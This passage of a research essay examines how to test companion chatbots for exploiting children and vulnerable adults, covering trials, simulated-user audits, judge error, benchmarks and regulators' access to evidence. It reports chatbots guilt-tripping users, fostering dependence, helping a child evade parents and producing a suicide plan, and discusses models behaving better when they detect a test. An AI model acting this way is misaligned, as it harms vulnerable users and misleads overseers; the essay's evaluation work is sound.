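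The trial also provides evidence from real people for part of Williams and colleagues' argument. Participants liked a friendly chatbot less after a month than their early ratings suggested, so a developer who trains on ratings of single conversations will tend to make a chatbot friendlier than its users would want in the long run.

The third trial is more reassuring. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. Four weeks later, 40 of 65 word game players were still playing, while only 14 of 65 Replika users were still chatting. This result counts against the view that companion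 apps are unusually addictive. However, the people assigned to Replika had not sought it out, and regulators are concerned about people who do.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users, 439 of whom answered a second time. More intensive use at the start predicted more companionship and personal disclosure later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. A survey cannot easily separate the effect of having a companion from the effect of whatever led people to want one.

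### Evidence of benefit

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises earlier findings that AI companions relieve momentary loneliness by making users feel heard, but that heavy, dependent use can make loneliness worse, particularly for people with little human support. De Freitas, whose team documented the manipulative goodbyes, had previously found that AI companions reduce loneliness.

These results are compatible with the trials, because a conversation can ease loneliness for an evening without making the person less lonely three weeks later. That relief still has value, especially to a housebound person who has no one to call. This is one reason to ban particular tactics before banning AI companions themselves, since nothing in the goodbye experiments suggests that users would enjoy companions less without the pleading.

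Evidence on disabled users is harder to interpret. In *Collective Voice* (2025), 26 people in recovery from eating disorders tried two support chatbots over ten days. One was a general wellness chatbot, and the other drew on the experiences of people who had recovered. Use declined over time for 12 participants with the general chatbot and for 6 with the other. But continued use doesn't necessarily mean better health, and in a study of a companion app the same figures might be considered a warning sign.

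### Are vulnerable people more affected?

To answer this question, a study has to compare how the same system affects vulnerable people and others. Guingrich and Graziano did this with the 78 Replika users who finished their trial. They divided them into a group of 31 with more mental health conditions, loneliness and neuroticism, and lower self-esteem and social health, and a less vulnerable group of 47. The more vulnerable group did not report a greater effect on their social lives. With so few people, though, the comparison could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of about two thirds of a standard deviation.

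People who wanted company more at the start were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their relationships. Most of them thought the effect was good. Fang and colleagues found more dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot or saw it as a friend. None of these traits is on the AI Act's list of vulnerabilities, but they fit Helberger and colleagues' view that vulnerability depends on the relationship between a person and a system. These findings are correlations, however, and dependence may lead to trust as well as result from it.

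In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked on a link. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

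Heiding and Lermen's study of seniors included no younger people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked on AI-written emails and 12% on ordinary control emails. The 101 participants had university affiliations and were not recruited for their age. The seniors clicked much less often, but this is not evidence about age, because the university study used emails tailored to their recipients, while one of the emails to the seniors offered a free coffee.

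Studies also disagree about whether personalisation makes AI much more persuasive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some that find an increase of about three percentage points and others that find little or no effect. Most laws that protect children don't depend on this research, because few people doubt that a nine-year-old is easier to fool than an adult. These studies don't provide enough support for assuming that lonely adults or healthy 70-year-olds are easier to fool than other adults.

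### Does serious harm follow?

None of the trials found serious harm, but they were unlikely to detect it. If a chatbot caused one user in 10,000 to attempt suicide over a month, a trial the size of Fang and colleagues' would have about a 90% chance of recording no cases, but there would be 10,000 cases among 100 million users. Ethics committees also require researchers to protect participants, which tends to remove the conditions under which the worst outcomes occur.

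The remaining evidence comes from people who have already come to harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who had developed delusions while talking to chatbots, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average. Romance may keep people in harmful conversations, or people who are already absorbed may simply be more likely to turn romantic.

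Collections of shared conversations can't show how common harmful messages are, because people post what is shocking or funny. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an analysis of 35,390 Replika excerpts that users had posted, including harassment, verbal abuse and messages about self-harm. The chatbot started some of these exchanges and went along with the user in others. The excerpts also don't show whether anyone hurt themselves as a result.

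The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths contain more detail about individual lives than any of this research. Megan Garcia's case settled before a court could decide what had caused her son's death. I think chatbots have probably contributed to serious harm in some cases, but we don't know how many, or whether the cause was manipulation or a failure to respond to a crisis.

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing almost $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite, but the total does not separate AI-written scams from other fraud. Their own study ended when participants clicked a link, before anyone could lose money.

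### Who is missing from the research

The trials by Fang, Kirk, Guingrich and their colleagues enrolled only adults, as did the goodbye experiments. Children, the group that most of the laws protect, are therefore absent from the studies best able to show cause and effect. There are good reasons not to assign lonely children to spend a month with a chatbot that encourages attachment, but this leaves claims about children based on test accounts, surveys and a small number of real logs.

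None of these trials recruited people because they were disabled, in debt, unemployed or recent migrants. Guingrich and Graziano asked about income but left it out of their measure of vulnerability. A representative sample of 2,000 adults will include many people in these situations, but too few in any one of them to detect anything smaller than a large effect. People with dementia are probably the hardest to study, since many cannot give informed consent or reliably answer a questionnaire about how a chatbot has affected them. The man in case B could lose €1,400 a year to a sales assistant, but none of these experiments tested whether a chatbot sells more unnecessary insurance to customers who seem confused.

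## How can a model be tested for exploitation?

Tests for exploitation usually start with simulated users, so that no vulnerable person is at risk. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), for example, paired simulated users in distress with a chatbot instructed not to direct them to human help. Doing this with real people would be indefensible. Such a test shows what the chatbot does, but a tester still has to determine whether the law forbids that conduct.

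### From legal elements to measurements

To enforce Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, a regulator has to establish a listed vulnerability, exploitation, distorted behaviour, significant harm and a causal link. A tester needs a measurable proxy for each.

| Legal element | What a tester can measure | What the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Replies to simulated users with and without a sign of it, such as a stated age | Signs that real people give and the simulation leaves out |
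| Exploitation | How often the chatbot does something on a coded list, such as answering a goodbye with guilt | Harmful conduct that nobody has listed |
| Distorted behaviour | Whether the simulated user stays longer or changes a decision | How a real person would react |
| Significant harm | Replies that make harm more likely, such as advice to drop a friend | The harm itself |
| Causal link | Whether the simulated user still stays when the tester removes the behaviour | Everything else in a real person's life |

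Tests with simulated users are weakest at measuring harm. A tester can count how often a chatbot advises a simulated child to drop her friends, but can't observe whether a real child would lose friends as a result. How much this matters depends on the law. Washington's list of manipulative techniques concerns conduct, so a good simulation could supply much of the evidence for a case. Under the AI Act, the same simulation would cover only part of what a regulator must prove, and evidence for the rest would have to come from real users.

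### Building matched users

A matched pair test runs the same conversation with and without a sign of vulnerability and compares the chatbot's behaviour. The two users should otherwise be as similar as possible. If a child writes about school and an adult writes about his mortgage, the topic could explain any difference in the replies. It would be better for both to describe a quarrel with a friend.

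Test results also depend on how the user reveals the vulnerability. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, put the same questions to 13 models with no hint of who was asking, with a hint such as a mention of a school friend, and with an instruction that the user was aged 7 to 11. They scored how well each reply suited a child on a five-point scale. The average rose by 0.89 points with the hint, and by another 0.78 with the stated age. A tester who always states the age will therefore overestimate how well chatbots respond to the many children who never mention it.

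For adults, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) built 30 simulated users by combining five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance or someone to depend on. It compared these users with psychologically healthy ones who wanted the same six things. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built its simulated users from real people's Reddit posts to imitate their writing style, and matched users of interest with controls.

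These comparisons cover age and mental health. To test whether a chatbot exploits someone's economic situation, a tester would have to write new pairs, such as two people who ask about the same loan, one of whom is three months behind on rent.

### Running long conversations

A chatbot that behaves well at the start of a conversation may not do so later. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that open-source models gave safe replies 85% to 100% of the time at the first turn, but that this did not reliably predict their later behaviour. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' test, concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, and the increase was earlier and sharper when users wanted to depend on the chatbot.

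*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) used the same 50 virtual patients for every model, which makes the models easier to compare. It recorded the turn at which each model first overstepped a boundary. With this measure, a company can tell whether a safeguard prevents a breach or only delays it.

Even a long test is much shorter than the four months that the girl in case A has spent with her companion. Roeingh asks how a provider could test, before release, for harm that may emerge only over time. If the product has a memory, testers could partly address this by giving the chatbot an invented history of earlier conversations before the test begins. They would then learn how the chatbot treats a child who already seems attached, but not whether it would have caused that attachment.

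A tester also has to repeat each conversation, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran every combination of user and chatbot three times. Three runs are enough to find behaviour that occurs in most conversations, but measuring behaviour that occurs in one in twenty takes hundreds of runs.

### Scoring the replies

The tester needs a list of behaviour codes defined precisely enough that two readers would usually apply them the same way. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses four codes for behaviour that reinforces companionship: excessive agreement, human-like expressions of feeling, attempts to keep the user talking, and suggestions that the chatbot is better than human company. Another four cover behaviour that maintains boundaries, such as referring the user to other people or declining to play a human role. Washington's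 statutory list could be used as a set of codes with little change.

A coded list should not reward cold replies. On the scale in *CompanionBench* (2026), a chatbot can get the lowest mark either for fostering dependence or for replying "I'm just an AI, please consult a professional". To get the highest mark, it has to maintain the boundary while being warm.

People cannot read tens of thousands of conversations, so human raters usually label only a sample. Another language model, called a "judge", uses the same definitions to label all the conversations, including the sample. Comparing the two sets of labels on the sample shows how often the judge is wrong.

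### A worked example

Suppose a simulated thirteen-year-old says goodbye to a companion app in 1,000 conversations, and a matched adult does so in another 1,000. The judge finds guilt-inducing replies in 80 of the child's conversations (8%) and 50 of the adult's (5%), a difference of 3 percentage points.

Some of that difference could be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.011

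or 1.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 3 points, from about 0.8 to 5.2. It excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true gap could be anything from trivial to large.

This calculation assumes the conversations are independent. If the tester used only 50 simulated children and 50 simulated adults, and each said goodbye 20 times, conversations with the same user would tend to turn out alike. A correlation of just 0.1 between conversations with the same user would widen the interval to roughly −0.7 to 6.7 points, which includes zero. Matching can make the result more precise. Suppose the app used guilt on both users in 30 of the 1,000 pairs, on the child alone in 50 and on the adult alone in 20. Analyzing the results by pair would then narrow the interval to about 1.4 to 4.6 points.

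The judge also makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of guilt-inducing replies that it correctly flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent replies that it correctly passes. Suppose these are 90% and 97%. The judge misses one guilt-inducing reply in ten, but it also flags 3% of innocent replies, and because innocent replies are so much more common, the false alarms outnumber the misses. The tester can correct for both:

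true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.08 − 0.03) ÷ 0.87, or about 5.7%, for the child and (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ 0.87, or about 2.3%, for the adult. Both rates are lower than the raw figures, but the child now gets guilt-inducing replies 2.5 times as often as the adult instead of 1.6 times.

The correction depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If it were 95% instead of 97%, false alarms could account for all 50 of the adult's flagged replies, and his corrected rate would be zero. If human raters checked 200 innocent replies and found that the judge had passed 194, its true specificity could still be anywhere from about 94% to 99%, so the tester would need more labels.

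The judge may also produce more false positives when it can see that the user is a child. If its specificity were 97% for adults but 94% for children, the corrected rates would be 2.3% and 2.4%, so the judge's errors would account for nearly all of the difference between the uncorrected rates. A careful tester would therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each group and, where possible, hide the user's age from the judge.

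A rate of 5.7% is far below the 37% that De Freitas and colleagues found on five real apps, but the risk accumulates for a child who uses a companion and says goodbye to it every day. If each session carries the same independent risk, she has about a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.943¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one guilt-inducing reply in 100 sessions, and would get about six on average. The adult would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one, and would get two or three on average.

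### Why equal rates do not clear a system

If both corrected rates had been 5.7%, the tester could say that the app does not single out children for guilt-tripping. The tester could not say that children are safe with it, because the same conduct harms only the child if she is the only one who believes the chatbot and stays.

Conduct that harms a vulnerable user may be good for most people. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the highest risk where ordinarily supportive replies reinforced the simulated user's particular vulnerability. For example, validation can comfort someone who has had a bad day but strengthen the beliefs of someone who is becoming delusional. Equal amounts of validation for both users in a matched pair test would therefore be a reason for concern.

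A tester should therefore report each group's rate as well as the gap between groups. Under Washington's law, an app that uses guilt in 5.7% of goodbyes to minors has a problem regardless of how it treats adults. Under the AI Act, a gap would be useful evidence that the system makes use of a vulnerability, but the lack of a gap would not be a defence. The toy that dares children to climb furniture, for example, might give adults the same dares. Neither the rates nor the gap measures how strongly a reply affects the reader.

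A gap is not always bad, because a good chatbot treats children differently, for instance by suggesting that they talk to an adult they trust. Even that advice needs care, since the adult might be the one causing harm. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing harm, and found that about a quarter included unqualified advice to turn to a parent or family member.

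### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers can run on many models. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first benchmarks for dark patterns in chatbots. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) tested child safety by scoring how well models refused 200 adversarial prompts. Scoring refusals works better for dangerous requests than for emotional dependence, because a child who says goodbye to a chatbot is not asking for anything it could refuse.

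Newer benchmarks also examine relationships. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) includes prompts from children who rely on a chatbot emotionally. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) wrote teenage and adult versions of the same scenarios for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, the large test closest to a matched pair design. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* describes a test of 11 consumer apps in which an AI played the child through each app's ordinary interface.

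| Benchmark | Simulated users | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench (Kran and colleagues) | Single prompts, no comparison group | Six dark patterns | Dark patterns in 48% of conversations on average, 30% to 61% depending on the model |
| INTIMA (Kaffee and colleagues) | Single prompts from people seeking companionship | Reinforcing companionship or setting boundaries | Reinforcement more common in all four models |
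| CAREBench (Krishna-Kumar and colleagues) | Single prompts from children and from people who target them | Unacceptable replies | 2.3% to 58%, depending on the model |
| KIDBench (Arif and colleagues) | Children aged 7 to 11, up to five turns | How well replies suit a child, out of 5 | 2.7 to 3.3 with no hint of age, above 3.8 with a stated age |
| SIM-VAIL (Weilnhammer and colleagues) | People with psychological vulnerabilities and healthy controls, up to ten turns | 13 mental health risks | More concerning behaviour towards vulnerable users |
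| ImpactBench (Archiwaranguprok and colleagues) | Matched teenagers and adults, six turns | 809 measures of benefit and harm | Models avoided harm in 53.1% of evaluations |
| KORA Apps (KORA) | Children aged 10 to 17, short chats | 26 risks to children | 47% of conversations failed |

These percentages are not comparable, because each benchmark defines failure differently. They also don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because most of the benchmarks use prompts that invite failure. DarkBench's 48% averages very different patterns. The most common, at 79%, was changing the meaning of a text that the user had asked the model to rephrase, which has little to do with vulnerability. Attempts to foster a sense of friendship were nearly as common, at 77%, but many of the prompts used to test for this asked for a friend. The 14 models tested are also old now, with GPT-4o and Claude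 3.5 Sonnet among the newest.

A low overall failure rate can hide a higher rate in the category most relevant to exploitation. Claude Fable 5 failed only 2.3% of CAREBench, most of which concerns people who want help in harming children. In the category on emotional dependency, it failed 17% and GPT-5.5 failed 44%. One prompt in that category came from a child whose parents had taken away the phone because of a chatbot friend. Another model, Kimi K2, replied that the parents could not remove the chatbot from every device and suggested using a library computer or a school tablet.

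Kaffee and colleagues found that models set fewer boundaries when users revealed vulnerabilities. This is close to the pattern a matched pair test is designed to detect. But they compared different prompts, so the subject of the conversation may explain part of the difference. For example, a chatbot has more reason to be warm to a person who mentions depression than to one who asks whether it has a name.

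ImpactBench matches its users, but its 48,540 conversations are spread over 809 measures and ten models, which leaves about six for each combination. If a chatbot used guilt in 5.7% of goodbyes, a test of six conversations would miss it about 70% of the time. A benchmark this broad can show testers which behaviours to examine, and they can then run the thousand conversations needed to measure a particular one.

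A benchmark score can also drop for reasons other than exploitation. In KIDBench, weaker models' replies got worse over five turns mainly because the models refused more often and gave less emotional support, not because they became more harmful.

KORA's test is the most useful for judging a product, because a company's instructions and filters can change how the underlying model behaves. KORA also ran 22 checks on each app's settings, policies and sign-up process, comparing a minor's account with an adult's. The settings looked safer than the conversations, so an inspector who examined only the defaults would have overestimated the apps' safety.

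Herlin's separate test, *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, reports that scores rose by an average of 26 points when the model had information that the user was a child, but by only 14 points on psychological and emotional safety. Age assurance alone may therefore be less effective against emotional dependence than against other risks.

### Do simulated children talk like real ones?

Simulated children write only roughly like real ones. Three people read 100 messages from the simulated children used by Arif and colleagues, and judged 70% clearly child-like, 26% slightly off and 4% not child-like at all. The researchers also had to keep the model playing the child from refusing, since a model trained to be safe may decline to ask what a curious eight-year-old would ask.

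*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) checked its simulated children against CHILDES, a collection of real children's speech. Models performed up to 11.5% worse with the youngest simulated children than with standard users. Comparing simulated messages with real speech is a better check than asking adults whether the messages sound right, but children may not type to a chatbot the way they talk to a parent.

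A simulated user's reactions must be realistic as well as its wording. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with real people and found that the simulated ones were more eager to agree and to form a relationship. Real people were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more so. When a simulated user became more agreeable, the model became less agreeable in its next reply, whereas real people and models each became more agreeable in response to the other. A simulation could therefore miss the spiral of agreement that a tester wants to find. It could also exaggerate the problem, because a simulated user who wants a relationship from the start gives the chatbot more opportunities to offer one.

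A simulated user's behaviour should not be treated as proof of distortion. If a simulated girl stays online after a guilt-inducing message, the tester has mostly learned something about the model that plays her. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* warns that its simulated users' small response to a sycophantic chatbot is no evidence that such a chatbot is safe for people.

A tester can reduce the problem by writing the user's messages in advance, so that the chatbot faces the same pressure in both halves of a pair. But a fixed script stops making sense if the chatbot says something unexpected. Scripts probably work best for short exchanges such as goodbyes, and a simulated user is probably better for longer conversations. Young people or teachers could review a sample.

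### Do judges agree with experts?

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In CAREBench, kappa was 0.55 between the judge and parents, compared with 0.52 between two parents. The ImpactBench judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, a kappa of 0.67. Weilnhammer and colleagues instead measured the correlation between their judge's ratings and those of 27 clinicians. It was 0.49 between the judge and a clinician, and 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same item.

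Model judges therefore agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but the parents disagreed about more than a fifth of the replies. If sensible adults cannot agree whether "I'll be here all alone" is a guilt trip, a better judge will not settle it. Legislators or regulators have to define what counts as one, preferably with examples.

The judge in the worked example would have a kappa of about 0.73 against perfect labels, so the example is somewhat optimistic. Agreement also depends on the behaviour, and judges are least consistent on some of the behaviour that matters most for exploitation. In DarkBench, the three judges' kappas for agreement with people ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 on harmful content, but from 0.27 to 0.73 on sycophancy.

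A judge may also favour models from its own developer. In DarkBench, Google's Gemini judged Gemini models' promotion of Google more leniently than the other judges did. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Anthropic models both to play the users and to judge the replies, and an Anthropic model was rated safest. When they retested that model with an OpenAI model in both roles, the Anthropic model's score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a ten-point scale. That was still the lowest score, but a regulator who intends to fine a company should use more than one judge.

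### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave better if it suspects that someone is testing it. Franklin and colleagues would count this as deception if the system does it intentionally and gives a false picture of how it normally operates. Either way, it makes the test less informative. Suppose that a chatbot suspects a test in half of the test conversations and uses no guilt in those. A corrected rate of 5.7% in the test would then mean a rate of about 11% among real users, who give it no reason to suspect a test.

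A chatbot that behaves better when it detects a test can also distort comparisons between groups. Language models are better at writing like adults than like children, so a simulated child may look more artificial than a simulated adult. The chatbot would then behave better with the child, and the test would understate any tendency to exploit children.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which the chatbot recognised the audit, and their clinicians rated only 1% of the exchanges as clearly artificial. But a model can detect signs of a test and change its behaviour without mentioning them in its output, and the nine models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Testers need to check again whether each new model recognises the audit.

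Misbehavior in a test is informative even if the model detected signs that it was being tested. Good behavior is weaker evidence, because those signs may have caused it. Testers can make a good result more credible by using the real app, avoiding melodramatic stories and checking whether the rate of misbehavior changes when the messages look more like those of real users. A provider can also compare the test with its own usage logs.

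Companies can also train their models on a published benchmark, deliberately or not, which raises the models' scores without making them safer in other conversations. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues withheld some of their prompts to check for this. A regulator could do the same by publishing its coded list but not its simulated users.

### Writing Article 5 in logic

Some researchers also hope to automate part of the legal assessment. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) translates parts of Article 5 into a formal logic of obligations that software can reason with. Roughly, under the rule on vulnerable people, a system ought to be prohibited if it exploits a vulnerable group, is intended to distort behaviour and results in harm. Given an invented system and the relevant facts, the software proved that the prohibition followed. When one fact was missing, it found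 a counterexample.

Translating the Act into code can easily change its meaning, and this code differs from the Act in three ways. It covers vulnerability due to age and disability but not due to a person's social or economic situation. It requires a purpose of distorting behaviour, although under the Act an effect is enough. It also omits the Act's requirement that the harm be significant. In these respects it is closer to the Commission's 2021 draft than to the final text. A programmer could correct all three in a few lines, and formal code makes such omissions easy to find.

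The larger difficulty is that someone has to tell the program whether a companion app exploits children. The software can work out what follows from that fact, but it cannot establish the fact from 1,000 transcripts. The same is true of distortion and harm. For vague terms, Lawniczak suggests fuzzy logic, which gives a statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, though the experiments so far have not included it. Somebody would still have to decide how true it is that six guilt-inducing messages in 100 evenings cause a child significant harm, and at what value the ban applies.

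## What can be learned from a service in use?

Two companion apps could rent the same language model. One remembers what its users say, sends them a notification at nine every evening and charges extra for a more affectionate character. The other does none of this. A test of the model would give both apps the same score, because memory, notifications and prices belong to the service built around it.

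Goutbeek (2026) points out in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that every prompt uses some of a company's computing power, so a company that sells subscriptions has some reason to help users quickly. A company that sells advertising earns more the longer they stay.

Many people who come to rely on a chatbot emotionally began by using it for work, and a test on their first day would have found nothing wrong. Learning what happens in the third month requires studying people who are using the service.

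### Switching a feature off

Online companies routinely give random groups of users different versions of a product and compare the results. They usually do this to increase use, but the same method can measure harm.

Suppose the app with the nine o'clock notifications has 40,000 teenage users and switches the notifications off for a random half of them. Eight weeks later, 9% of those who still get the notifications use the app after midnight at least four nights a week, compared with 7% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation. The company also can't argue that lonelier teenagers chose to have notifications, because it chose at random who got them.

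Suppose also that 2,000 teenagers in each half had written about being lonely before the experiment began, and that their figures are 18% with notifications and 11% without. The notifications add 7 points for lonely teenagers and about 1.4 for the rest. That would be strong evidence that the feature affects vulnerable users more, which no test with simulated users can provide. The company should choose the groups in advance, because comparing enough groups will turn up a difference in one of them by luck.

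The experiment would not show that anyone slept less, because the teenagers without notifications might lie awake using another app. Users may react to losing a feature as well as to being without it. Goutbeek recounts that when Replika removed erotic roleplay, some users mourned as if they had lost a partner, and the company reversed the change. Running the experiment on new users avoids that problem but provides less evidence about people who are already attached.

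### Conversation logs and surveys

Logs record what a chatbot said to real users over months. In a suit against OpenAI, the parents of Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with their son. Such a count is good evidence of how the service behaved towards one person, but it cannot establish what he would have done without ChatGPT.

A company can study millions of users' conversations without its analysts reading them. Software labels each conversation, and the analysts see only the totals, leaving out groups so small that somebody might recognise a member. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed more than three million ChatGPT conversations automatically and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones, a pattern that an average across all users would hide.

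Rare behaviour is hard to count this way. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 1.2 million of 800 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. If the software wrongly flagged one unattached user in a thousand, it would add about 800,000 people to the count.

Logs also omit life outside the app. A company can survey users about their sleep, friends and mood, and repeat the survey with the same people to see whether these change, though the people doing worst may be the least likely to answer a second time. It should survey children directly, since parents can underestimate their children's use, as in the French survey that Galissaire describes. Surveys are most informative when combined with an experiment, because the company can then compare the answers of two groups that differed only by chance at the start.

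### Test accounts and internal documents

An outsider can open an account and record what the service does. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate did this with accounts posing as 13-year-olds. According to Goutbeek, within two minutes ChatGPT had explained how to self-harm, and after 65 minutes it had produced a suicide plan. A law clinic at the university Sciences Po ran the practical tests for its joint report with BEUC on AI companions.

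An auditor who keeps an account open for three months can record notifications, discounts and changes in tone, none of which appear in a test of the model alone. Auditors should repeat the work in several languages, because safeguards trained mostly on English text may be weaker in languages such as Estonian. But a test account cannot show how many real children had the same experience.

Internal documents can show what a feature was for and what the company knew. They may include the goal of a launch, the results of earlier experiments and the measure of success used in training. In August 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta guidelines that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passage. A transcript of such a conversation would not have shown that the company had approved this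 kind of exchange in advance.

Documents are weaker evidence about effects. A plan to increase evening use doesn't prove that evening use rose, and a tactic that a model learned in training may not appear in any document. Companies that expect lawsuits also write less down.

### What a controlled trial involves

A company or university can also recruit volunteers. The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues shows how much work this takes. It consisted of nine experiments, covering three subjects in three countries, with 10,101 participants recruited online. Each experiment followed the same steps:

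1. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for instance on a public policy or on two investment funds.
2. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of them to read cards with one-sided information. The rest talked to the Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them.
3. For half of those who talked to the model, its instructions told it to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, they told it not to deceive.
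4. Participants rated their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.
5. The researchers revealed that the charities, funds and supplements were invented, and participants had to take a quiz to confirm that they understood.

The cards were one-sided too, so any extra effect of the chatbot came from something other than a biased selection of facts. The choice of comparison still affected the results. The chatbot had the least effect on health decisions, partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive.

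In the policy experiments, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when its instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they did not, but the two versions changed people's minds about equally well. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change, perhaps because the model used them on people who were already resisting. A regulator who counts appeals to guilt in transcripts is therefore measuring the model's conduct, and should not assume that more of them means more influence.

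Paying the study's participants would have cost roughly $90,000 if each person took half an hour and received $12 an hour plus a $3 bonus. A month-long trial in which 2,000 people chat for ten minutes every weekday would cost about $80,000 at the same hourly rate. Neither figure includes pay for researchers or for the people who label conversations. A large AI company can easily afford these costs, but a start-up with one companion app may not be able to.

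Dividing 10,101 participants among three subjects, three countries and three conditions leaves about 370 people in each combination. If 2% were especially susceptible, like the users the chatbot singled out in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, each combination would include only seven or eight of them. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so a trial in one country may not settle a case in another. Akbulut and colleagues leave companionship and the exploitation of vulnerable groups to future research.

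### Who holds the evidence and who can demand it

The company running a service holds nearly all the evidence about its use. Users can download their own conversations and give them to a researcher, and their phones record how long they spend in each app. But only the company has the experiments, the full logs and the internal documents. Goutbeek notes that companies have few obligations to share these, partly because AI companions are not on the AI Act's high-risk list.

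Legal duties to assess, monitor and report call for different kinds of evidence.

| Duty or power | Evidence that fits it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| UK data protection impact assessment | Test accounts and a small trial before launch; logs for later versions | The Information Commissioner's Office, on demand |
| EU KIDS Act assessment before release (proposal) | Simulated users; trials with consenting adults | Authorities under the AI Act |
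| EU KIDS Act monitoring after release (proposal) | Experiments on features, logs, repeated surveys | The same authorities |
| California's annual report on companion chatbots, from July 2027 | Counts of referrals to crisis services, taken from logs | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data |
| Investigation under Article 5 of the AI Act | Experiments, logs and internal documents | The AI Office or a national authority |
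| Researcher access under the Digital Services Act (DSA) | Data on systemic risks | Approved researchers, for very large platforms and search engines only |

California's report will reveal little about exploitation. A company that makes many crisis referrals may have many users in distress or may be better at noticing them, and the number of referrals does not measure dependence. A bill that two Democrats introduced in the US House in July 2026 is more relevant to exploitation because it would require developers to regularly assess the risk that their chatbots foster emotional dependence (Whitford, 2026).

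The monitoring duty in the EU KIDS Act is the best suited to harm that develops slowly. But it exempts small firms, so a company with twenty employees could run a companion app with a million users, and nobody would have to check what happened to them after the first month.

Regulators have considerable powers to demand evidence, such as the AI Office's data retention orders and the US Federal Trade Commission's orders to chatbot companies. The European Commission (2026) has used the DSA to request information from Snapchat, YouTube and app stores about protecting minors. Galissaire explains that authorities could use their existing AI Act powers to enforce the new duties under the EU KIDS Act. In a lawsuit, a court can also make the company hand over documents to the family suing it.

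Independent researchers have much weaker rights. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million average monthly users in the EU, well above the DSA's threshold of 45 million. In April 2026, the Commission was still considering whether to designate the feature as a very large search engine. Goutbeek warns that designation would cover searches but not the conversations in which people become attached.

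### Testing on children and people in crisis

Akbulut and colleagues say causing real harm in an experiment is not defensible, and an internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised their work. Their principle rules out giving lonely children a more manipulative chatbot, but not removing a suspected risk. In the notification experiment, for example, half the children get a product that is probably safer and the rest get what they would have had anyway. If early results show clear harm, the company should stop the experiment and switch the feature off for everyone.

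Consent is harder. In 2012 Facebook altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's news feeds for a week without specifically asking them, and many were angry when they found out two years later. Researchers studying children normally ask both the child and a parent for consent, but some teenagers would be in danger if their parents learned what they tell a chatbot. For a low-risk change such as fewer notifications, an ethics committee might reasonably accept a clear notice and an easy way to opt out.

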